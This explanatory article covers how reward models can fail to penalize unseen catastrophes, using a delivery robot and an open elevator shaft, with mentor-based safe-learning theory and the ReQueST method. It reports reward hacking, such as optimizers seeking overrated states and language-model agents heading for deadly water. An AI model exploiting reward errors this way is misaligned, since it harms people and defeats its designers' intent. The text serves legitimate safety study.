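# How reward models can recognize catastrophes absent from their training

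## What is a danger that a reward model has never seen?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behavior in place of a human judge. People can't watch and grade everything the system does, so they grade a limited sample, engineers fit the model to those grades, and the system then learns to earn high scores from the model. Robots, game-playing programs and chatbots have all learned this way. But engineers don't crash trains or poison patients to collect training examples, so the worst outcomes are usually missing from the data, and the model may have to score its first disaster after the system is already in use. Researchers are studying how a reward model can give a low score to a dangerous situation that its training never contained.

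Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by acting and receiving scores. At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot, its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action, which leads to another state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. The reward is the number it receives at each step, and training changes the policy to increase the total. For a video game, designers can use the points on the screen as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is not clear what formula to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A rough formula can lead to behavior that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

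### From human judgments to a score

Christiano and colleagues had people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the clip in which the agent behaved better. The reward model gives every step in a clip a score, and the steps add up to a total R for the clip. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two totals into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

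If the totals are equal, the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either option, and if A's total is two points higher, it predicts that they will choose A 88 percent of the time. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the predicted total. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

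Developers of language models follow much the same steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three: training a model that can follow requests, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model. These steps are now one stage in a longer training process. In robotics, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for judging robot behavior using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and image systems.

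### The robot and the elevator shaft

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels through an office building. People have compared clips of it on ordinary floors, and they like to see it advance and dislike to see it rattle the parcel. The reward model that fits their choices is

score = progress − ½ × bumpiness

where progress is the distance gained toward the destination in one step, and bumpiness is the reading of a sensor that points at the floor ahead.

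| Next step leads onto | Progress | Bumpiness | Score | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Carpet | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Door sill | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Open elevator shaft | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | No |

The model works on familiar floors. Ten steps on tile total 9 points and ten on carpet total 7, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the tile clip 88 percent of the time, and we can suppose that they do. Then a mechanic leaves the elevator doors open while the car is on another floor, and the shaft lies on the straight line to the destination. The sensor detects no surface there and returns a roughness of zero, so the model gives the shaft a score of 1.0, higher than any floor in the building.

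The arithmetic was correct, but a fitted function returns a number for every input it can accept, and "progress minus half the bumpiness" has no output that means "no idea". Much more elaborate models have the same defect. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators of robot behavior and found that none could indicate that the evidence was insufficient. When no camera view showed the task at all, most of the evaluators that judged progress by comparing two moments still indicated progress.

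Nothing in the data lowers the shaft's score either. Suppose a second reward model is identical to the first except that it subtracts 1,000 points wherever there is no floor. Every clip that people compared showed a floor, so the two models make the same predictions about those comparisons and fit the data equally well. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that, in general, no single reward function fits preference data best. In their setting, fixing the score of one reference action can make the best fit unique, but that cannot help with a state that nobody compared with anything. Learning theorists have proved formal impossibility results based on related observations. In practice, the training procedure determines which model results, and a procedure that favors simple formulas will pick the first model, which sends the robot down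 the shaft.

Most real reward models are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so it takes experiments to find out how they score strange inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on inputs increasingly unlike their training data, using eight datasets of images and text. The outputs tended to drift toward a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without looking at the input. For a model that learns numerical scores by minimizing squared error, that guess is the average score. Giving the shaft an average score is better than giving it top marks, but the score is still too high. The average over the three familiar floors in the table is 0.67, so a robot choosing between the shaft and the door sill would still take the shaft. The paper also found exceptions to this drift, including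 on adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to mislead the network, so a reward model won't always give a strange input the average score.

Researchers call the general problem distribution shift. It occurs when a model receives out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) put the problem on the field's early research agenda, using the example of a cleaning robot that encounters its first office pet and tries to wash it with soap. They worried most about silent failure, where the system is wrong but remains highly confident.

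### Why maximizing makes it worse

Because the robot takes the option with the highest score, one overrated doorway is likely to affect its choice, whereas it would seldom matter if the robot wandered at random. Suppose ten routes are equally good and the reward model scores each one 0.3 points too high or too low, independently and with equal chance. The errors average zero in expectation, but the robot will take an overrated route unless all ten scores are too low, which happens about once in a thousand cases.

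*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of the same effect. A text generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49 percent each and true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 percent and a true quality of 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the reward model overvalues. The reward model scores the three at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It looks useful on the two common outputs because it ranks the better one higher. Without optimization, the generator's average quality is 0.74. If the generator maximizes the score, it always produces the third output, and quality falls to 0.4.

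Overrating a state is more dangerous than underrating it, because the agent seeks out states that the reward model overrates. If the agent avoids an underrated state, it loses at most a good opportunity. A stronger optimizer also reaches states further from the training examples, where the preference data hardly constrain the score (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) found that searching harder against a learned reward cut a simulated robot's true performance by up to 76 percent, even though the reward model still agreed with most of the human judgments held back for testing.

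### Mistakes that no later lesson can repair

More feedback can correct a reward model's ordinary errors. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that compared clips by their true game score, and collected its judgments only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless volleys. The researchers concluded that human feedback also has to continue throughout training. Judges can then see new behavior as the policy changes and mark it down, which improves the reward model.

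The repair depends on the agent going to the bad state first. Leike and Reddy (2019) observed in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that existing methods of learning from feedback required this, so they can't be used where a visit is unacceptable. A clip of the delivery robot falling down the shaft would be very informative, and people would surely prefer any other clip to it. But by the time the clip exists, the robot is destroyed and the mechanic working below may be dead, so retraining can only help later robots.

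Amodei and colleagues discussed this as the problem of safe exploration. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and common methods choose them at random or treat the unknown as promising. In a video game, the worst an action can do is lose the game, but a real helicopter can crash. Engineers often rely on hard-coded rules, such as one that makes the helicopter climb whenever it flies too low. Such rules work when the hazards are few and known, but Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could list every hazard for an agent that runs a power grid.

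A catastrophe, in this literature, is an outcome so bad or so irreversible that it must not happen even once. Paul Christiano (2016), in *Learning with Catastrophes*, gave the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He judged a learning method separately on the probability of a catastrophe and the reward it earns if none occurs. The separation matters because an average hides rare events. If a delivery robot loses 1,000 points for a fall and falls once in 100,000 deliveries, the falls lower its average by a hundredth of a point per delivery, less than the difference between one step on tile and one on carpet. Christiano also counted an outcome as a catastrophe only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in circumstances we could expect it to handle. A ceiling collapsing on a robot would not count, because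 that is bad luck and not the fault of a reward model.

### Unvisited, unlabeled and unforeseen dangers

"Never seen" can mean several things, and a method that works for one may be useless for another. The important difference is where knowledge of the danger can still be found.

An unvisited danger is one that the agent has never experienced but that people would recognize if someone showed it to them. For example, any employee who saw a picture of the open doors of the elevator shaft would tell the robot to stop. Leike and Reddy built a simple version, a flat map with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the corner opposite the trap, reached the goal quickly and had no reason to explore further. Reward models that learned from its experience learned nothing about the trap.

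An unlabeled danger is missing from the reward or safety data but present in other data that the model was trained on. Suppose the robot also cleans, and its reward model was built from a language model trained on many warnings against mixing bleach with ammonia. Nobody has graded a clip of a robot doing it. The system contains the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge may not affect the score. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, tested three robot reward models, two of which drew on general models of this kind. The instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. In the video, the lid hits the bowl, yet all three models' scores kept rising. Tian and colleagues accept that web data contain plenty of accidents, but they consider such data an imperfect substitute for examples of robot misbehavior that people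 have judged.

An unforeseen danger appears in neither the training data nor the designers' plans. For example, the building's owner might apply a new floor sealant that reacts with the rubber of the robot's wheels and gives off a toxic vapor. Nobody has combined the two before, so no text describes the result, and a person looking at a picture of the corridor would see a clean floor. Asking people for examples cannot help here, and neither can drawing on what a model has read. The remaining option is a general form of caution, perhaps triggered by an odd sensor reading, that doesn't require identifying the hazard.

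Which category a danger belongs to depends on the system as well as the hazard. The shaft is unvisited for any robot that has never encountered one, and it is also unlabeled if the robot's reward model was built from a language model trained on a wide range of text. The sealant's danger is no longer unforeseen once the first accident report is published.

### What a correct penalty requires

A reward model has to score a dangerous state below the alternatives. The robot will stay out of the shaft only if the shaft scores lower than every other choice, including standing still and waiting for help. A negative score isn't enough, because preference data don't determine where zero is. Adding ten points to every step, for example, changes no comparison between clips of equal length.

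The penalty also has to be large enough. Suppose a shortcut past the open doors gains 2 points and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall. An agent that maximizes its expected score will refuse the shortcut only if the penalty for a fall is about 2,000 points, and the rarer the accident, the larger the penalty has to be. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the incentives were wrong. Language-model agents moved around a grid that contained a goal and deadly water, and they lost one point for every step. The smaller models learned to head for the water. They apparently mistook it for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because a quick death lost fewer points than a long, aimless walk. A larger model reached the goal in one training run, but not consistently across runs.

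It is hard to infer the size of a penalty from human comparisons. When people prefer the corridor to the shaft, we learn that the shaft is worse but little about how much worse. If the corridor scores 10 points higher, the Bradley–Terry formula already gives their choice a probability above 99.99 percent, so a gap of 1,000 points fits the same answers almost equally well.

Finally, the penalty must not apply to things just because they are new. Most unfamiliar things in an office are harmless, such as a Christmas tree or a replaced carpet. Penalizing every departure from the initial state also makes an agent resist changes that people make, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out.

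A danger detector can fail by passing a dangerous state (a missed danger) or flagging a safe one (a false alarm). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Liang and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to spot moments when a robot's task had gone backward. When it compared two moments at a time, it caught 36 percent of the setbacks, and a third of its alarms were correct. When it saw the whole video, it caught 24 percent, and about three quarters of its alarms were correct.

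When deadly scenes are rare, even a low false alarm rate causes many needless stops for each real danger. If the delivery robot meets 10,000 unfamiliar scenes in a year and two are deadly, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones will stop the robot needlessly about 500 times. This may still be worthwhile, since each stop takes only minutes and a fall could kill someone, but only as long as the building's staff keep the detector switched on.

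## Can any learner be guaranteed to avoid a catastrophe it has never seen?

Data alone can't guarantee that a learner will avoid a catastrophe it has never seen. Two reward models fit the delivery robot's training clips but score the open shaft differently, and more comparisons of ordinary floors won't show which one is right. A guarantee needs something more, such as an assumption about the world or a person the learner can ask. Learning theorists have worked out fairly precisely what would be enough.

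### What data leave open

Engineers can also learn a reward from demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make an expert's behavior optimal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar that even unlimited data from an expert leave part of the reward undetermined. Suppose we add 5 points to the robot's reward whenever it enters the mail room and subtract 5 points whenever it leaves. These changes cancel over a round trip (with a small adjustment if later points count for less), so the best behavior stays the same and demonstrations can't show whether the reward includes them.

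*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proved that two rewards can fit the same behavior and still rank policies very differently after an arbitrarily small change in how the environment responds. For example, suppose a maneuver leaves a robot on the left side of a ramp half the time and on the right side half the time. A reward of 1 point on either side averages 1 point. So does a reward of 1,001 points on the left and −999 on the right, and an expert who maximizes the average would behave identically under both. If a worn wheel changes the odds to 49% left and 51% right, the first reward still averages 1 point, but the second averages −19.

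In practice, reward models for language models can also diverge on unfamiliar data even when they are almost equally accurate on familiar data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found this in a comparison of 25 reward models. When two models whose pretraining runs had started from different random numbers each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

### Asking a mentor

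An agent can't safely fill every gap in its training by experiment, because some mistakes are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments, each with two actions, *a* and *b*. In one, *a* gives a point every round, while *b* leads to a state that gives no reward and can't be escaped. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking that state, so no algorithm does well in both. Kosoy calls such a state a trap and points out that most learning algorithms with performance guarantees either assume there are no traps or accept falling into them during training.

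In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent consult a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted system. In each of T rounds, the agent observes an input x, a list of n numbers describing its situation. It then either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who demonstrates the action its fixed policy prescribes. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that taking action y avoids a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened already.

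The agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of its payoffs. If every round carries a risk of one in 1,000, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. To survive 1,000 rounds with 99 percent probability, the agent has to keep the risk per round to about one in 100,000.

The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn about them only from what the mentor does. A robot that drives past an open shaft learns that it didn't fall, but not whether the risk of falling was one in ten or one in a million.

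Plaut and colleagues measure success by regret, the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's:

regret = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

The goal is for regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also approaches zero. This is much stricter than the usual standard in learning theory, which requires only that the average loss per round approach zero. Suppose the risk of catastrophe in each round is 1/√T. The average risk approaches zero as T grows, but over 10,000 rounds the agent faces a 1 percent risk 10,000 times and is practically certain to fail.

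### Why a few questions are not enough

Without further assumptions, no learner can be guaranteed to avoid a catastrophe it has never seen. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions an agent asks its mentor grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The result holds even if the agent knows every input in advance.

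The proof constructs such an environment, where each input is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two actions. We divide the range into equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which action is right there. The right action carries no risk, while the wrong action's risk rises gradually from zero at the section's edges to a small peak in the middle. Because the coin tosses are independent, the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking the mentor about one.

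With a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 31,623 sections, the agent can ask about at most 3 percent of the sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and it will guess wrong about half the time, on roughly 484,000 rounds. If the risk rises with a slope of 1, each wrong action has an average risk of only one in 126,000, but over that many rounds the agent has just a 2 percent chance of survival. With 100 million rounds, 10,000 questions and a million sections, the chance falls to about four in a million.

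The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would survive at least 61 percent of the time.

### What makes a guarantee possible

The main assumption that Plaut and colleagues make is local generalization, the idea that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If π is the mentor's policy, there must be a number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

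|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Both terms on the left describe the agent's chances in situation x, one if it takes the mentor's action for x and the other if it takes the mentor's action for x′. They differ by at most L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.05 apart, taking the action for x′ adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

Without this assumption, it can be impossible to learn safely from even a very simple mentor. Suppose one short stretch of inputs, in an unknown place, requires a special action, and any mistake is fatal. An agent that rarely asks the mentor will probably never ask about that stretch, but will almost certainly enter it over enough rounds.

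Local generalization isn't enough, though, because the coin-toss environment already satisfies it. The difficulty there was that the mentor's policy could be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the policy to belong to a known class that isn't too rich, and they measure richness in two standard ways.

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in a class can produce every combination of two actions. Consider the class of rules "cross a gap if it is narrower than c", with one rule for each value of c. For any single gap, some values of c lead to crossing and others don't. For two gaps of different widths, no value of c leads to crossing the wider one but not the narrower one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the coin-toss environment, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as sections are added. A neural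 network of fixed size usually has a finite VC dimension, but it can be in the billions, and the guarantee weakens in proportion.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing each input and revealing the right action after each guess. It is infinite for the gap rules, because the opponent can always present a width that earlier answers haven't settled and declare the learner's guess wrong.

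The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs if the Littlestone dimension is finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, it still holds as long as the inputs are smooth. Inputs are smooth if the opponent picks a probability distribution for the next input instead of the exact input, and the distribution makes no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as a uniform draw would, where σ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

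### How the algorithm works

For two possible actions, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. The agent replaces the class of possible mentor policies with a finite list that approximates it, and gives every policy on the list the same weight.
2. In each round, with a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation, and then reduces the weight of every listed policy that would have acted differently.
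3. Otherwise it draws a policy from the list, favoring those with more weight, and looks up the action that this policy recommends.
4. It searches its record for the most similar earlier input at which the mentor chose that same action. If even this one is further away than a set threshold, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record.
5. If the input is close enough, the agent takes the recommended action.

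The weighting, which comes from a learning method called Hedge, limits the number of mistakes. Under local generalization, the similarity check limits the extra risk from each mistake to L times the threshold. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on the total extra risk. The agent doesn't need the value of L.

For n features, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor, and the expected number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both rates meet the goal, but very slowly when n is large. With ten features, halving the bound on regret requires a run about two million times as long. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner can ask about 720,000 questions in a million rounds.

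A separate algorithm for one-dimensional problems gives more encouraging numbers. It splits the range of inputs into narrow buckets, asks the mentor once in each bucket and reuses the answer there. When the agent has used a bucket many times, the algorithm cuts it in half and asks again where necessary. For a gap rule with widths between 0 and 1, L equal to 1 and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees that one setting of the algorithm asks at most about 158,000 questions and has a total chance of catastrophe no more than 0.4 percentage points above the mentor's. The theorem also holds when an opponent chooses the inputs, a case that the ordinary theory of online learning can't handle for these rules.

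### Doing well as well as staying safe

The 2024 model only requires the agent to survive, which a robot can do by staying in its charging dock. It also compares agent and mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't penalize the agent for reaching a worse situation than the mentor would have. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes both limitations. Its agent has to earn rewards in a world where its actions determine what happens next, where there may be infinitely many states and where nobody resets it after a mistake. Agent and mentor start in the same state but can then reach different ones. If the mentor reaches a state that gives 1 point per round and the agent gets stuck in one that gives none, the agent's regret grows by a point in every later round.

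The paper proves that the agent's average reward still approaches the mentor's, while its rate of asking approaches zero. As before, the agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Much of the proof depends on the agent not knowing its payoffs. Because the payoffs can't influence its behavior, the safety bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use one that treats drifting away from the mentor's likely states as the catastrophe. An agent that rarely drifts spends its time in states about as good as the mentor's, and usually acts as the mentor would there.

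Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Constructing the list of policies takes a lot of computation, and when there are many features, the number of questions still grows almost as fast as the number of rounds. They suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

### Starting from a list of possible worlds

Kosoy's agent decides when to ask without measuring similarity. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and how an advisor behaves in it. At intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it hasn't discarded. If the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent lets the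 advisor decide. It updates the probabilities after every observation and discards hypotheses that become too unlikely.

The advisor must be what Kosoy calls sane, meaning that it never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of taking the best action. Under these conditions, the agent's performance approaches the best possible as its planning horizon grows. The agent can therefore outperform an advisor who is safe but slow, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent matches its mentor. The number of times the agent hands control to the advisor grows with the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires only about ten times as many handovers.

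Earlier versions of the theory made different assumptions about the advisor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* no longer required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* addressed the case where a disaster is already approaching and the advisor doesn't know how to stop it. In its example, the advisor can recognize the one correct plan among exponentially many but has to search for it at random, and every step of the search carries a small risk. As the plans get longer, the advisor working alone becomes almost certain to fail, while the agent's chance of failure approaches zero because its hypotheses narrow the search to a few plans.

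All these results require the true hypothesis to be on the list. If a smooth sensor reading means solid ground under every hypothesis, they all predict that the advisor might drive forward, and the robot won't ask about the shaft. Plaut and colleagues add that the calculations become intractable for realistic lists of hypotheses. They also note that when the number of states is finite, as Kosoy assumes, an agent with enough time can ask about every state. A real robot can't, because it never encounters exactly the same situation twice.

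Developers often penalize a language model for behaving differently from a trusted model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* showed that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the trusted model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do.

Researchers have also studied catastrophes in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options without knowing their payoffs. If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary loss, a standard method may need about a million times as many trials, because the number of trials grows with the square of the severity. The learner can avoid this by practicing where disasters do no harm, such as in a simulation, and concentrating on situations it suspects are risky. It can then cap the penalty for a catastrophe and still learn to avoid one. This works only if the learner's suspicions give every truly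 risky situation at least a fixed fraction of its proper weight, because the learner never practices on a hazard to which it gives no weight.

Christiano wrote in *Learning with Catastrophes* that reliably avoiding catastrophes usually requires strong statistical assumptions, and his own proposal relied on an oracle that can recognize catastrophes. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent combines Bayesian reasoning with a mentor.

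### When is a new danger close to an old one?

The delivery robot shows how much depends on the choice of features. Suppose its only feature is the bumpiness reading, which is 0.2 on tile, 0.6 on carpet and 0.0 at the open shaft. The shaft is then closer to tile than carpet is. If the robot has asked about tile and its threshold is 0.3, it will ask about carpet but drive into the shaft without asking.

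Local generalization still holds here, but only if L is large. At the shaft, the mentor's action (stop) is safe, while the action for tile (go) is fatal, so the payoffs differ by 1 over a distance of 0.2, and L must be at least 5. To keep the risk of reusing an earlier answer below one in 1,000, the robot would need an earlier reading within 0.0002 of the current one, so it would have to ask about almost every patch of floor. If we add a sensor that measures the depth of the nearest surface below, a 12-meter shaft lies far from anything familiar, and the robot will ask before it moves.

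Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical version of this problem. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped sharply at 3 millimeters, size alone would be a poor measure of similarity, and a better set of features would place the two spots far apart. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the assumption harder to satisfy for unknown dangers. Engineers install a depth sensor because they have already thought about falls, and they are less likely to have a suitable feature for a hazard nobody has considered.

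The agent only needs a way to tell how far a new situation is from those it has asked about, not access to the features. In practice, this requires a detector for out-of-distribution inputs. The theorems assume that the detector works perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that building one is an open problem. The detector could also guard a reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that a reward model should be accurate in states the agent has never visited, and suggested deferring to a human operator when the model receives an unfamiliar input. If the robot stopped and asked before using the score, the model wouldn't have to score the elevator shaft correctly.

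Similarity measures can also make harmless things look unfamiliar. If the features are poorly chosen, a small scratch on the wall may move an input a long way, and the robot will then ask about harmless things. People often avoid new dangers by reasoning about causes. They could conclude that a nuclear war would be disastrous without surviving one or relying on a close resemblance to an earlier war. The distance between two inputs' features captures little of this causal knowledge.

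Even with a perfect detector, the agent depends on what its mentor knows. That knowledge is usually enough for an unvisited danger such as the shaft, but not for an unforeseen one such as the sealant's vapor. If an unsuspecting mentor sent the robot into the vapor, the robot's regret would be zero because it did what the mentor would have done. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use AI at all.

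## Can a reward model learn about danger from imagined behavior?

The agents in the last section asked a mentor only after reaching an unfamiliar situation. That works for a robot that can still stop at an open elevator shaft, but it is too late for a car that has started to skid. Designers can also ask people in advance by showing them computer-generated situations. For example, people can label an animation of a delivery robot driving into a shaft as a disaster, so no real robot has to be wrecked.

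Reddy, Dragan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). The map with a goal and a trap that Leike and Reddy described comes from the same project. The method has worked in simple simulated worlds, provided the simulator can produce the danger or something close to it and people recognize what they see.

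### From recordings to a reward model

ReQueST has six steps.

1. An agent or a person moves around in the real environment, and researchers train a world model on the recordings. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will follow from an action.
2. A search program uses the world model to construct trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that are worth asking about.
3. A person watches these trajectories and labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe.
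4. The researchers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far. It is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Reddy and colleagues used four.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model's scores.
6. The agent starts work. It tries out action sequences in the world model, takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted total reward, and then plans again.

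The ensemble's average prediction gives a probability for each label, and the designers decide what each label is worth:

score = P(good) × R_good + P(neutral) × R_neutral + P(unsafe) × R_unsafe

On the map, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with an 80 percent chance of being neutral and a 20 percent chance of being unsafe would score −2. The designers set the size of the penalty, which is hard to infer from comparisons, so people only have to recognize the disaster.

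### Deciding what to ask

People can't label everything a simulator could produce, so the search looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful a label for the trajectory would be, p is the trajectory's probability according to the world model, and λ sets how much that probability matters. ReQueST runs four searches in each round, each with its own J.

| J is high when | Purpose of the label | Where the queries went on the map |
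|---|---|---|
| The networks in the ensemble disagree | To settle cases that earlier labels leave open | The borders of the goal and the trap |
| The predicted reward is high | To catch bad behavior that the model overrates | At first the far corner, later the goal |
| The predicted reward is low | To add examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data | The trap |
| The trajectory is unlike those already labeled | To cover neglected regions | The corners of the map |

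Optimizers tend to find overrated states, and the search for high predicted rewards makes good use of that tendency. If the world model can produce an open shaft, the search will lead to it, because the delivery robot's faulty formula scores it 1.0. A person then labels the shaft unsafe before any robot has moved.

The value of λ can decide whether this happens. Suppose the world model gives a step onto tile a probability of one in ten and a step into an open shaft a probability of one in a million. Tile scores 0.9 and the shaft scores 1. If λ is 0.001, the shaft's total is 0.986 and the tile's is 0.898, so the person sees the shaft. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.862 and 0.877, so the person sees another clip of tile. The probability term keeps the clips realistic enough to judge, but it also steers the search away from rare events, which include most catastrophes.

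### The test on the map

For the test, Reddy and colleagues moved the agent's starting point from the lower left corner of the map to the upper right, so it had to get around the trap. They compared ReQueST with two methods that used feedback only on real trajectories from the training environment. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, and in the other, it moved at random.

ReQueST's reward model recognized all the unsafe states in the evaluation data, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two reward models recognized none, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST also corrected a second error. The first demonstrations showed neutral steps near the start and good ones at the goal, farther up and to the right, so the early reward model gave even higher scores to positions beyond the goal. The search for high rewards led to positions in the far corner,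 and labeling them neutral corrected the error.

However, this was an easy test of imagined examples. Reddy and colleagues wrote the map's rules of motion into the program instead of learning them, and each query was a single jump from the start to any position. They also set λ to 0, so the search could put the agent straight into the trap without penalty. They described the setup as a sanity check in which a λ of 0 should do best and an infinite λ should fail. The reward model learned about the trap even from queries about random positions, though it needed more of them. The result shows that labels for unvisited places can protect an agent, but not that a learned world model would generate those places.

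The other two tasks needed different settings. In the first, a classifier began with handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and then had to recognize 0 to 4. A moderate λ worked best (0.1 when searching for disagreement and 0.01 for novelty). But the program that generated the practice images had been trained on all ten digits, as if a robot's simulator had been trained on the hazards missing from the reward model's data.

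The second was a car racing game in which leaving the road counted as unsafe. An infinite λ worked best there, meaning every state had to follow from the previous one according to the world model. With more freedom, the search produced clips that made no sense to a viewer. Removing the search for low rewards hurt performance most in this game, because cars seldom leave the road in ordinary data.

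Reddy and colleagues concluded that queries should stay realistic when the test resembles training, and can be less realistic when it doesn't. Designers worried about an unknown catastrophe may not know which case they are in. When the researchers tested the map and digit models in the training environment, ReQueST's imagined behavior gave it no advantage over the methods that used real data, and it sometimes did worse.

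Two more limitations matter for catastrophes. A program with access to the true rewards supplied all the labels, so the experiments didn't show whether people could give useful ones. The standard procedure also trained the world model on random exploration, which can lead to disaster. Reddy and colleagues suggested reusing one world model for many tasks, so that each task requires less exploration, or using safe demonstrations instead. Reusing the model still requires some random exploration, so it doesn't help when even one accident would be unacceptable.

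### People, apples and a cliff

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) removed both limitations in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. They built a 3D game in which the agent has a first-person view and collects three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The arena has no walls, and the game ends if the agent falls off the edge.

Twenty people spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and the researchers trained a world model on about 15,000 of their recordings. Labeling the imagined clips took another ten hours. For each clip, a person used the mouse to draw a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple. If the agent came too close to the edge or fell, the curve had to drop at once to the lowest value. The first 500 clips showed random behavior. For the next 200, the researchers searched for action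 sequences with especially high or low predicted rewards.

The standard reinforcement learning agent, which learned from the true rewards by trial and error, fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all slips by the people who recorded the exploration. Its agent was less capable, eating an average of two apples per game while the standard agent ate three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its games.

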